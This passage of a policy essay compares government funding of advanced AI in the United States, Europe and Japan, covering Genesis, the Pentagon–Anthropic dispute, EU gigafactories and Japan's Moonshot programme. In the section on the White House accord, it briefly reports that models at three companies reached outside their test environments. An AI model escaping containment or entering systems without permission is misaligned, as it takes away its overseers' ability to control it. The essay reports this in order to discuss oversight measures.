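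Clayton describes the motive as a response to threat, as Taylor's theory of creative insecurity would predict. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because coming second would increase the dangers from adversaries. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him adding that being first would make those dangers easier to address. His statements settle the second step of Goertzel's conjecture for the United States, since they show that its leaders regard advanced AI as a national interest.

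### Following the money

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to Genesis. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the money comes from more than 15 agencies and takes the form of research awards, funding calls, datasets and research facilities. The White House did not break down the sum or say how many years it covers. Some of it may be the value of things the government already owned.

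The Department of Energy named its first 278 Genesis projects on the same day. The research money available for them is about $293 million, not the $5 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. That averages roughly $1 million each. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to help build and run nuclear plants. The department chose the projects from about 5,000 applications, or roughly one in eighteen. According to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), selection does not commit the department to provide funding, and it may cancel negotiations for any reason.

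Companies plan to spend far more. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives 2026 capital spending of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together that is up to about $740 billion, or 148 times the $5 billion.

| Money | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis, all agencies | more than $5 billion | Announced, period not given |
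| Genesis, the Energy Department's first 278 projects | about $293 million | Available, awards under negotiation |
| Genesis, support from partners | more than $800 million | Announced, partly in kind |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion | Requested |
| Capital spending of four companies, 2026 | about $740 billion | Planned |

The ratio compares unlike things. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery vehicles, the companies are building some of their data centres abroad, and much of the equipment will run ordinary cloud services. But capital spending leaves out researchers' salaries, and the figures omit other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, also spend heavily, although a good part of their money goes to renting computers from these same four companies, so adding it would count that part twice.

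The Genesis figure is also only part of what the US government spends on AI. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, the first year its request listed them separately, including about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. Adding that request to Genesis lowers the ratio to about 40 to 1. For 2027 the Pentagon requested more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare, which would lower the ratio to roughly 13 to 1 if Congress grants all of it. But most of this money buys drones, which need far less capable software than a frontier model. Spending by the intelligence agencies is secret, so the full total is not public.

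The companies' $740 billion is about 2.3% of American GDP, a larger share than the famous state programmes took. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% in its peak year. Carl Coe, the Energy Department's chief of staff, called Genesis "on par with" the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but its $5 billion is about a seventh of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Even if agencies spent all of it in one year, it would be about 0.07% of federal spending, compared with 1% for the Manhattan Project at its height.

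The American race to superintelligence is mainly a private investment boom, though it sounds like a state crash programme in speeches. The United States meets every condition for heavy state funding except one, because private funders are already paying for the work.

### Steering with other people's money

A government that does not pay for the technology can still influence who builds it, where and on what terms.

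**Contracts.** In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is at most $800 million in total, about a thousandth of the four big companies' capital spending in 2026. In the early 1960s the military was the largest buyer of American semiconductors and could shape that industry through what it bought. It is now a minor customer of the AI companies, valuable to them more for prestige and access than for revenue.

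**Equity stakes.** The US government became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in the summer of 2025. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) describes the deal as converting $11.1 billion of CHIPS Act funding into almost 10% of the company, without board seats. Other reports give $8.9 billion, which leaves out $2.2 billion that Intel had received earlier. The government got the shares largely in return for money it had already promised.

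In June 2026 Trump said he was exploring a similar idea for AI companies, so that the public would share in their profits. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5%. CNA's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* reports that the company was seeking a valuation of up to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, ten times the announced funding for Genesis. Anthropic was not in such talks. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in both companies, he answered "I might".

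Thubron reports the objection that the government would own companies it also regulates. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, worries that officials would then care more about whether the investment pays off than about the public interest. A stake without board seats, like the one in Intel, would also give the government money but little control over the technology.

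OpenAI has discussed federal loan guarantees for chip factories, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had not sought them for data centres. A guarantee costs the government nothing unless the borrower fails, and it lets the company borrow more cheaply. Tax law already provides similar help. Since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A company that buys $100 billion of servers can cut that year's tax by $21 billion instead of spreading the saving over several years. The total deduction is the same, so the benefit works like an interest-free loan, but it does not appear in any AI budget.

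**Power and permits.** Chips need electricity, and connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and to open federal land to them, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for them. In November it lent Constellation, a power company, $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy for twenty years. But states and towns, not the federal government, issue many of the permits, and local opposition to data centres comes from both parties.

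In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security (Federal Register, 2026). It led to a voluntary system under which companies show the government their frontier models before releasing them. Officials can check the models for dangers and learn before other countries do what the models are able to do, such as finding holes in software.

The White House reviewed its AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but decided not to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A group of advocates then wrote to Trump asking him to release it, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Outsiders cannot tell what the tests cover, whether a model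 has ever failed one or what would happen if it did.

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a public agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee them all. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems without permission. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached outside their test environments.

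Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that its text leaves room to turn the steps into law later. On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to hire auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), but missing either deadline would not break the law.

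### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has treated one of the signatories, Anthropic, much more harshly. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The talks broke down in early 2026, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

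The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the laws behind this label to deal with suppliers that might let an enemy spy on military systems or sabotage them. The designation shuts a company out of defence contracts and stops other contractors from using its products in their defence work. It works as a threat because Anthropic could lose customers that also sell to the Pentagon, which could hurt it a great deal. Losing only its own contract, worth at most $200 million, would hardly have hurt it.

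Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling stood.

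The government has a serious argument, because elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight, and a general can't rely on a tool that its maker might alter or withdraw during an operation. But every AI developer, including those the Pentagon still buys from, can influence its models. If that ability alone makes a company a risk, the label depends in practice on whether the company accepts the government's terms. The Pentagon could also have bought from someone else without applying the label.

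Official behaviour has also been inconsistent. TechSpot, Thubron's publication, ran a headline about the Pentagon blacklisting Anthropic while the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using its models. Four days after the appeals court ruled, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord beside Trump at the White House.

The dispute shows how far a state can push a private developer. Anthropic did not give way, and in June it filed for a stock-market listing. The Pentagon got a model on terms it liked because a competitor was willing to provide one.

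### The case for a state project, and the case against

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument for government control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that start-ups could not protect the most dangerous technology in the world from Chinese spies, and that no private chief executive should control it. He predicted that the government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably with companies as contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are for weapons. The commission's proposal that year was broadly similar.

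Supporters also favor a single project for safety reasons. Companies racing one another have an incentive to cut corners, while a single project could slow down at a dangerous moment without losing to a domestic rival. Altman and Amodei have backed proposals to pace development, according to CoinGape, but a company that slows down alone mostly helps its competitors.

The most obvious objection to a state project is its cost. To replace $740 billion a year of private investment, Congress would have to raise federal spending by about a tenth. Taking over existing companies would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and OpenAI alone might cost $1 trillion. A state project would not need to match everything the companies build, since much of their equipment serves ordinary customers, but one that spent a tenth as much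 would probably fall behind them.

The law is a further obstacle. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorization from Congress. A president has more authority under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but that power falls far short of ownership. Officials threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

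The government would also need people to run such a project. It employs excellent scientists at its national laboratories, but the people who know how to train frontier models work mostly for companies that pay far more than federal salaries allow. This is one reason Genesis relies on outside models. The Manhattan Project drew scientists who feared a German bomb, and a national emergency might draw AI researchers in the same way. Without one, officials would end up contracting with the companies again.

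Guarded sites would make theft harder, and the June order already lists protection from theft by adversaries among its aims. But a secret project would also hide its accidents from outside researchers who might explain them, and the decision not to publish the testing framework suggests that the public would learn little. It is also unclear whether a project on this scale could stay hidden. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would see a huge desert data centre by satellite and would try to sabotage it before it gave America dominance.

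The objection about concentrated power seems the hardest to answer. Today a president who wants an AI system for an alarming purpose has to find a company willing to provide it, and Anthropic's refusal shows that a company may decline. But OpenAI's agreement shows that this check is weak, because it works only if every capable company refuses. A single state project would remove even that check. Aschenbrenner's worry about private chief executives is fair, but his remedy would move their power to a president who already commands the army and the spy agencies.

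Some of this would be easier to accept in a project shared with allies. They could divide the cost, and they have bargaining power because Dutch, Taiwanese and Japanese firms make equipment, chips and materials that American companies need. It would also be harder for several governments to misuse the result in secret than for one president. But more partners mean more leaks and slower decisions. Genesis has taken a small step in this direction by accepting Japan as a partner, but scientific cooperation does not commit either country to sharing a frontier model.

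### Ownership, rules or a ban

Members of Congress have proposed many alternatives to the administration's approach, and they disagree over whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft bill to regulate frontier AI. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) has sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection.

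Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two much more radical ideas. He would make large AI firms give the government seats on their boards and half their shares, so that Americans could "stop what's bad" and share the profits. In September he and Representative Greg Casar also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The proposals are in tension, because a government that owned half of the AI industry would lose a great deal of money by stopping it. This is a stronger version of Chilson's worry about a stake like the one in Intel. Sanders can reply that board seats would help the public enforce a ban from inside the firms.

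Much depends on which AI systems such a law covers. The main complaint about the precursor list is that it would outlaw AI already in use, as the libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, the process behind the usual argument for a Singularity. That ban would still be difficult to enforce, since AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code and there is no agreed measure of when help becomes self-improvement. Sanders wants to outlaw "superintelligence", and the September order adds to the confusion over terms by requiring federal agencies to use almost the same word for a chatbot that answers questions about passports.

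Opponents of a pause say China would keep going. Trump used this argument in September, when he said "Whoever wins AI wins" and rejected a slowdown. Those who want a ban think the race is a mistake because a machine that nobody can control would be as dangerous to the winner as to the loser. Neither side can prove its case in advance, but the case against a pause is weaker if China would accept limits too. On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI. After meeting Xi in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not say what they would be.

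Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Passing a ban would be much harder, since Trump could veto it and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Clayton's report on the federal role is due a few weeks after the new members take their seats.

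## What has Europe funded, and why?

Goertzel named Europe as a major actor in 2012, but no single government decides how much Europe spends on AI. The European Commission proposes common programmes, the EU's 27 governments and the European Parliament set their budgets, and each government also has its own programmes. Britain, which left the EU in 2020, decides separately. Private companies invest much less in frontier AI in Europe than in the United States, so European governments have more reason to fund it.

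### Who controls the money

EU governments set the common budget unanimously, for seven years at a time. The budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €1,270 billion in 2025 prices, or about €180 billion a year, according to Libnanews' *EU budget*. The national governments together spend roughly fifty times as much. Farmers and poorer regions receive a large part of the common budget, and their governments defend that share. In November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed a compromise for 2028 to 2034 that would still give 42.4% to farming, fishing and regional aid, and 27.7% to competitiveness, security and defence combined, according to Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026).

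A national government that wants to subsidise an AI company usually needs the Commission's approval, because the EU treaties forbid state aid that distorts competition between member countries. The rule stops governments from outbidding one another for the same factory and protects small countries from rich ones. The Commission relaxed it after Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany accounted for 53% of the aid approved under the looser rules in 2022 and France for 24%, according to Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner. Loosening the rules for AI would probably favour the same two countries.

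The European Investment Bank (EIB), which the member states own, sells bonds to raise money for loans. Borrowers have to repay, so its loans rarely suit research with no product in sight. Through the InvestEU scheme, the EU budget covers part of the bank's possible losses, which lets it take more risk and may persuade private investors to join. Officials count the public and private money together as investment they have "mobilised".

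Projected investment can be far larger than the public commitment. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) describes a fund for growing technology companies to which the EIB and its subsidiary have committed €1.25 billion. The fund's target is €15 billion, and the projected total investment is up to €80 billion, 64 times the EIB group's commitment.

### What is in the €200 billion?

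European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI in Paris in February 2025 and said it would mobilise €200 billion for AI. Open Future's essay *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* divides this into €50 billion from the Commission and €150 billion in private pledges. The public part came from programmes the EU had approved long before. More than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral, had announced the private part the day before the launch. Fortune (2025) reported their claim that international investors had "earmarked" the €150 billion for opportunities in Europe over five years.

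Earmarking the €150 billion does not contractually commit investors to spend it, and Open Future, a think tank generally wary of industry's influence on policy, doubts that the money is new. Venture capital for European AI companies was just over $10 billion in 2024 and has since risen to about $17.5 billion a year. Five years at the higher rate would supply about half of the €150 billion without InvestAI.

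In 2018 the EU set a target of €20 billion a year for a decade, which comes to €200 billion. InvestAI's €200 billion equals that total, though Warso and Keseru call it a tenfold increase on the target. If all the InvestAI money arrived within five years, it would double the planned yearly rate.

Nobody can say how much the EU has spent on AI, because it does not label that spending consistently. Programmes for research, regional development and health all pay for some AI projects. Under the current EU budget, the Commission planned to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI through its main research and digital programmes, or about 0.6% of that budget.

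### Gigafactories without builders

InvestAI's most specific promise was €20 billion for AI gigafactories. These would be data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where companies and researchers could train very large models. The Commission promised four in February 2025. When bidding opened on 30 July 2026, more than half a year late, the Commission wanted up to seven.

The headline figure had become €30 billion, with up to €10 billion public and at least €20 billion private. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne* describes this as a halving of public support, but some of the original €20 billion may also have been private, since the Commission had described it as a fund with outside partners.

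The EU is to provide half of the €10 billion and national governments the rest. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed only €1 billion, and that the other €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034. The limits for each project, listed in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, add up to the same totals:

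| Size of project | Number | EU money per project, first phase | EU money per project, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | up to 4 | up to €100 million | up to €400 million |
| Large | up to 3 | up to €200 million | up to €800 million |
| All projects | up to 7 | €1 billion in total | €4 billion in total |

The EU will promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, but it won't pay for construction. Its purchases can be worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match them. If the equipment costs €3 billion, the EU could buy €510 million of computing time and the countries another €510 million. The companies would have to find customers for the rest and pay for the building, staff and electricity.

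The American military similarly supported early semiconductor makers by buying their products until civilian customers could afford them. European governments would cover only about a third of the cost of a gigafactory's equipment, so the gigafactory would need private customers much sooner.

Only 18 of the 27 member states have joined the purchasing scheme. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers, runs the tender and has repeatedly postponed the 12 November deadline. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported an extension to 3 December after no bids had arrived. The lack of bids alone means little, because companies tend to submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium projects to 4 February 2027 because some countries had not finished the budget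 procedures needed to commit their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) gives 30 December as the current deadline for large projects.

Bidders also doubt that they can find customers. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals, but Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing the news site Reporter, says three participants described growing scepticism. Few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The rules require an even split between training models and running them, while industry experts estimate that current demand is about 30% for training and 70% for running. Companies that want better terms have reason to complain, but some are also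 hesitating in public. Deutsche Telekom was still wary of the economics in November, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

A Czech bidder, České Radiokomunikace, is already building a data centre near Prague and says the centre will open even if the bid fails. If so, a public contract would make the project less risky for its owners but would not be the reason it exists.

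No gigafactory is under construction. The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027, and each site should open within 18 months of signing its contract. Public buyers pay for computing time, not buildings, so they may pay nothing until 2028.

### The supercomputers that exist

EuroHPC has achieved more with its supercomputers. The EU allotted it up to €3.08 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its fastest machine, JUPITER in the German town of Jülich, cost about €500 million including several years of operation, and EuroHPC paid half. In November 2026 JUPITER ranked fifth in the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second European machine of that class should open in France in 2027.

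The ranking overstates Europe's position, because companies rarely enter their AI clusters in it. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly a quarter as many as the clusters American firms were building in 2024. EuroHPC also has 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, which give researchers and small companies access to supercomputers and help using them. EuroHPC puts the investment in these factories at €2.6 billion. The factories are useful to a university or start-up that wants to adapt an existing model, but a company training a frontier model needs a very large cluster to itself for months.

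### The budget for 2028 to 2034

Costa's compromise would set the next EU budget at €1,582.5 billion in 2025 prices, about a quarter more than the current one. (Some reports give €1.78 trillion, which includes expected inflation.) Horizon Europe, the research programme, would grow from €89.3 billion to €140 billion, though the Commission had asked for €154.9 billion. Funding for competitiveness would rise by 120% and for defence by 232%. None of these increases is specifically for AI.

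The Commission also wants to merge several programmes into a European Competitiveness Fund. Rubio and Alcidi (2026), in *The European Competitiveness Fund and the New InvestEU*, write that a common rulebook would in principle make it easier to apply for money. A start-up that now has to learn the rules of four programmes would need to learn only one set.

EU leaders failed to agree on a seven-year budget on 27 November after more than 12 hours of talks. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* reports that Spain and Italy wanted more for farming and the regions, while Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more emphasis on defence. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked for deeper cuts, and President Macron of France called the proposed reductions a "strategic mistake". Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December, less than two weeks before large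 gigafactory bids are due. If they fail, bidders will have to decide without knowing whether the other €4 billion will be available.

### France, Germany and Britain

France announced the largest national sum, €109 billion, in February 2025. Most of it was foreign and private money for data centres, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. The state's main investment plan, France 2030, had set aside about €2.5 billion for AI. Foreign companies might want to build in France without a subsidy because it has cheap nuclear electricity. Even so, in an interview reported in Fakti.bg's *Macron*, the president said that Europe was falling behind and that governments as well as companies needed to invest more.

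Germany promised €3 billion for AI in 2018 and raised this to €5 billion in 2020, to be spent by 2025. In July 2025, Merz's government adopted a new technology plan with the goal of AI generating a tenth of German economic output by 2030. That goal is about using AI, so Germany could meet it with American models. In November 2025, without waiting for a gigafactory, Deutsche Telekom announced a €1 billion data centre in Munich with Nvidia, mainly for industrial companies.

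Britain's plans for a supercomputer in Edinburgh show that a government can announce a project without budgeting for it. The Conservative government promised £800 million for the machine. The new Labour government shelved it in August 2024, saying that its predecessors had never provided the money, then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million. That month it also allotted £2 billion to its overall AI plan, including up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. In September 2025, American technology companies pledged to invest £31 billion in Britain, more than fifteen times what the government had allotted to its AI plan.

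### Does anyone mention superintelligence?

When von der Leyen launched InvestAI, she said AI would improve healthcare, research and competitiveness. By September 2025 she was calling a European AI "essential for our future independence". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave "technological sovereignty" as the reason for the gigafactories, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Warso and Keseru trace a change from 2018, when the Commission answered competition from America and China with a European framework of rules. Officials now talk more about building AI and less about regulating it.

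Defence is a second reason, and it receives more money. Chatham House puts EU defence spending in 2025 at about €381 billion, nearly double that of a decade earlier, with a growing share going to new technologies, including AI. National governments control almost all of this spending. Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave them a direct reason to fund drones and battlefield software, but a much less direct reason to fund large language models.

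The Commission did not mention superintelligence or AGI when it announced InvestAI, although it wanted gigafactories to train "the most complex, very large, AI models". Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 described the next generation of models as a likely leap towards AGI. The following month, in a speech arguing for a more flexible EU budget, von der Leyen said that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. A group of scientists later asked her to retract the forecast.

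Britain is the clearest case of a European government discussing superintelligence itself. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, warned that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI to a "super intelligence". His government spent an initial £100 million on a body, now called the AI Security Institute, that tests models for dangers. A leader can therefore take superintelligence seriously and have the state examine the technology without planning to build it, a possibility that Goertzel's conjecture leaves out.

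### A "CERN for AI"

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual example of European governments succeeding together. They founded it in 1954 to build accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Each member pays according to its national income, and the laboratory publishes its results. European AI researchers have asked for a similar laboratory for their field since 2018. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a frontier AI laboratory would cost a total of €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, more than twenty times CERN's yearly budget.

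InvestAI's gigafactories have little in common with CERN, although von der Leyen called the initiative "akin to a CERN for AI", according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Groups of companies will own the gigafactories, there may be seven instead of one, and each will sell computing time to customers who can keep their results secret. The nearest thing to a shared laboratory is RAISE, a network for scientists using AI that the Commission started in November 2025 with €107 million.

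Supporters of a single laboratory argue that Europe wastes its researchers and chips by spreading them over many small projects. This is a good argument, but CERN had two advantages that an AI laboratory would lack. Its discoveries had no immediate commercial value, so members had little reason to fight over them, whereas every government would want its own companies to profit from a frontier model. CERN's physicists also agreed on what machine to build. The Human Brain Project, which depended on one scientist's theory, shows the risk of concentrating money without such agreement. Developers of large models now agree much more than brain scientists did in 2013, so commercial rivalry looks like the more serious obstacle.

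### Mistral and the frontier

Three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. It became known for open-weight models, which let a bank or ministry run AI on its own computers. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as the main investor. The round was very large for a European start-up, but about a twentieth the size of OpenAI's that spring.

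None of the strongest public models in December 2026 is European, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, counts 40 notable American models, 15 Chinese and three European in 2024. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

Mistral can still do well commercially without leading. It offers customers control over the software and a supplier outside American jurisdiction, and the French armed forces ministry signed an agreement with it in late 2025. Europe also has enough talent. DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models, began in London, but Google has owned it since 2014.

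### Adoption or independence?

European governments could concentrate on using AI well and leave the development of frontier models to others. The four big American technology companies will spend as much in about 17 days of 2026 as the whole gigafactory programme is meant to raise, so a modest increase in European funding would not close the gap. European companies can build on foreign open-weight models, as Russian ones do, and demand for running models already exceeds demand for training them. Adapting a model to a factory also requires the factory's data and engineers, and Europe has many factories. In a military example from Chatham House, Ukrainian drones and AI systems reportedly often outperform Western ones because soldiers test them in battle, although Ukraine has far less computing power than America.

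A supplier could cut Europe off. Segal warns that AI companies could deny weaker states access to models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation, and the EU regularly has such disputes with American companies. Washington could also press a supplier to cut off access, as it has pressed Anthropic over military use. The best free models come from Chinese companies, which may stop releasing them. Segal also describes a worse possibility, in which AI speeds up its own development and countries that have fallen behind can never catch up. In that case, using older models well would not help Europe much.

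These dangers call for different remedies. To guard against a cut-off, Europe needs models running on machines in Europe that are good enough to keep hospitals and ministries working. That is affordable, since EuroHPC could keep copies of the best open-weight models ready on its own supercomputers. American chips are a smaller problem than American cloud services, because a supplier that stops selling chips cannot take back those already installed. To guard against being left behind for good, Europe would need to compete at the frontier, and €30 billion would not be enough for that.

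The gigafactories are an awkward compromise between the two. Reserving half of their capacity for training helps with independence but makes them harder to fill. The tender therefore lets large global cloud companies be major customers in the early years, and services those companies run there may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that these are probably the companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. The EU could avoid this by buying more of the computing time itself, but its governments have not yet agreed to fund the plans they have already announced.

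## What has Japan funded, and why?

In January 2020 the Japanese government adopted research goals similar to those in Dmitry Itskov's manifesto. They included freeing people from the "limitations of body, brain, space, and time" by 2050 and developing robots that learn for themselves and act alongside human beings by the same year. Japan had no prominent Singularity movement pressing ministers to adopt these goals.

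The goals belong to the Moonshot Research and Development Programme, which now has ten. The Cabinet Office also lists taming extreme winds and rain by 2050 and, by 2040, creating a care system that would let people enjoy life without health worries until they are 100. Some early suggestions went further. According to Univ Journal, they included virtual copies of the dead that could hold a natural conversation, and a way to suspend critically ill patients until doctors could treat them. The second idea is close to cryonics, the business of Danila Medvedev's company KrioRus.

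### How the Moonshot programme works

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs, sets most of the goals, and four research agencies carry them out. Each goal has a programme director who supervises several project managers, and the managers assemble teams from universities and companies. In the Cabinet Office's *About Moonshot Research and Development Program*, officials promise research "without fear of failure".

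Directors have to fund a range of approaches. Under the 2020 operating rules for the health goal, for example, the director must combine projects that use different methods, start doubtful ones small and stop any with no prospect of results. Under the quantum computing goal, five designs are competing to become a working system by 2030. The Fifth Generation project, by contrast, had committed itself to one kind of machine.

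Falling Walls, a Berlin science foundation, put the programme's starting budget at more than ¥100 billion over five years, about $1 billion at the time. By May 2025 the state had put ¥315.5 billion into the fund of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which runs seven of the ten goals, according to JST's public notice. The food goal has received another ¥12.8 billion, according to the agency that runs it. The total for these eight goals is about $2 billion. Even if that were spent in only five years, it would be about 0.06% of the national budget a year.

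The agencies hold the money in multi-year funds, so a large balance can remain unspent. The food fund had only ¥2.9 billion left by mid-2026, according to NARO's *新経済・財政再生計画改革工程表 2021に基づく四半期ごとの支出状況と基金残高等の公表* (2026). The medical research agency reported that the health fund still held ¥54.5 billion in March 2026, after paying out ¥1.2 billion in three months. At that rate the balance would last more than eleven years, but payments vary by quarter and the agency had already promised about ¥11 billion of it.

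Outside reviewers assess each goal in its third, fifth, eighth and tenth years, and the government decides after the fifth-year review whether to continue it. According to the Cabinet Office's review timetable, the government has continued all seven goals that have reached this point, and decisions on two more are due by the end of December 2026. That makes the review a weak check, but the reviewers have forced changes. They demanded a fresh start for the robot goal, and a new director held an open competition and chose 14 projects from 53 applicants.

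### What it has produced

The "body, brain, space and time" goal mostly funds what its researchers call cybernetic avatars, which are robots or on-screen figures that a person controls from elsewhere. The term also covers tiny devices that doctors would operate inside the body.

In its 2025 review of the goal, the council said progress was better than expected. One person had operated 20 avatars at once on simple tasks. Researchers had built a system that could connect more than 100 avatars doing different tasks, or 1,000 in simulation. They had tried avatars in customer service, teaching and childcare, and had controlled them with brain waves. Japan has therefore funded early versions of the components of Itskov's thought-controlled Avatar A.

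Researchers working toward the robot goal built prototypes that could do housework or help nurses under set conditions. They also tested a robot that installs solar panels on a simulated lunar surface, and used AI to find substances that help plants withstand harsh conditions. But the council wrote in its review of the goal that American and Chinese developers had meanwhile begun connecting generative AI to humanoid robots and testing them in factories and warehouses.

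The council kept the goals for 2050 and rewrote those for 2030:

| Area | Old target for 2030 | New target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating avatars | One person runs at least ten on a single task, as fast and accurately as one | Several people run at least ten avatars or robots on several tasks |
| Enhancing people | Anyone who wishes can strengthen body, mind and senses for particular tasks | Trials of remote work, of reading imagined letters and images from the brain to help disabled people communicate, and of treatments using devices in the body |
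| Robots | Robots that at least 90% of people feel at ease with, and two other kinds | A prototype humanoid that completes a series of tasks at a particular site with human help |

In a one-page summary, officials described the change to the avatar goal as an upward revision. That is doubtful because the new version requires more kinds of task but no longer requires one person to run ten avatars without losing speed or accuracy. The council also replaced its promise of enhancement for anyone who wanted it with medical trials, but kept the 2050 target of raising physical and mental abilities to the highest level.

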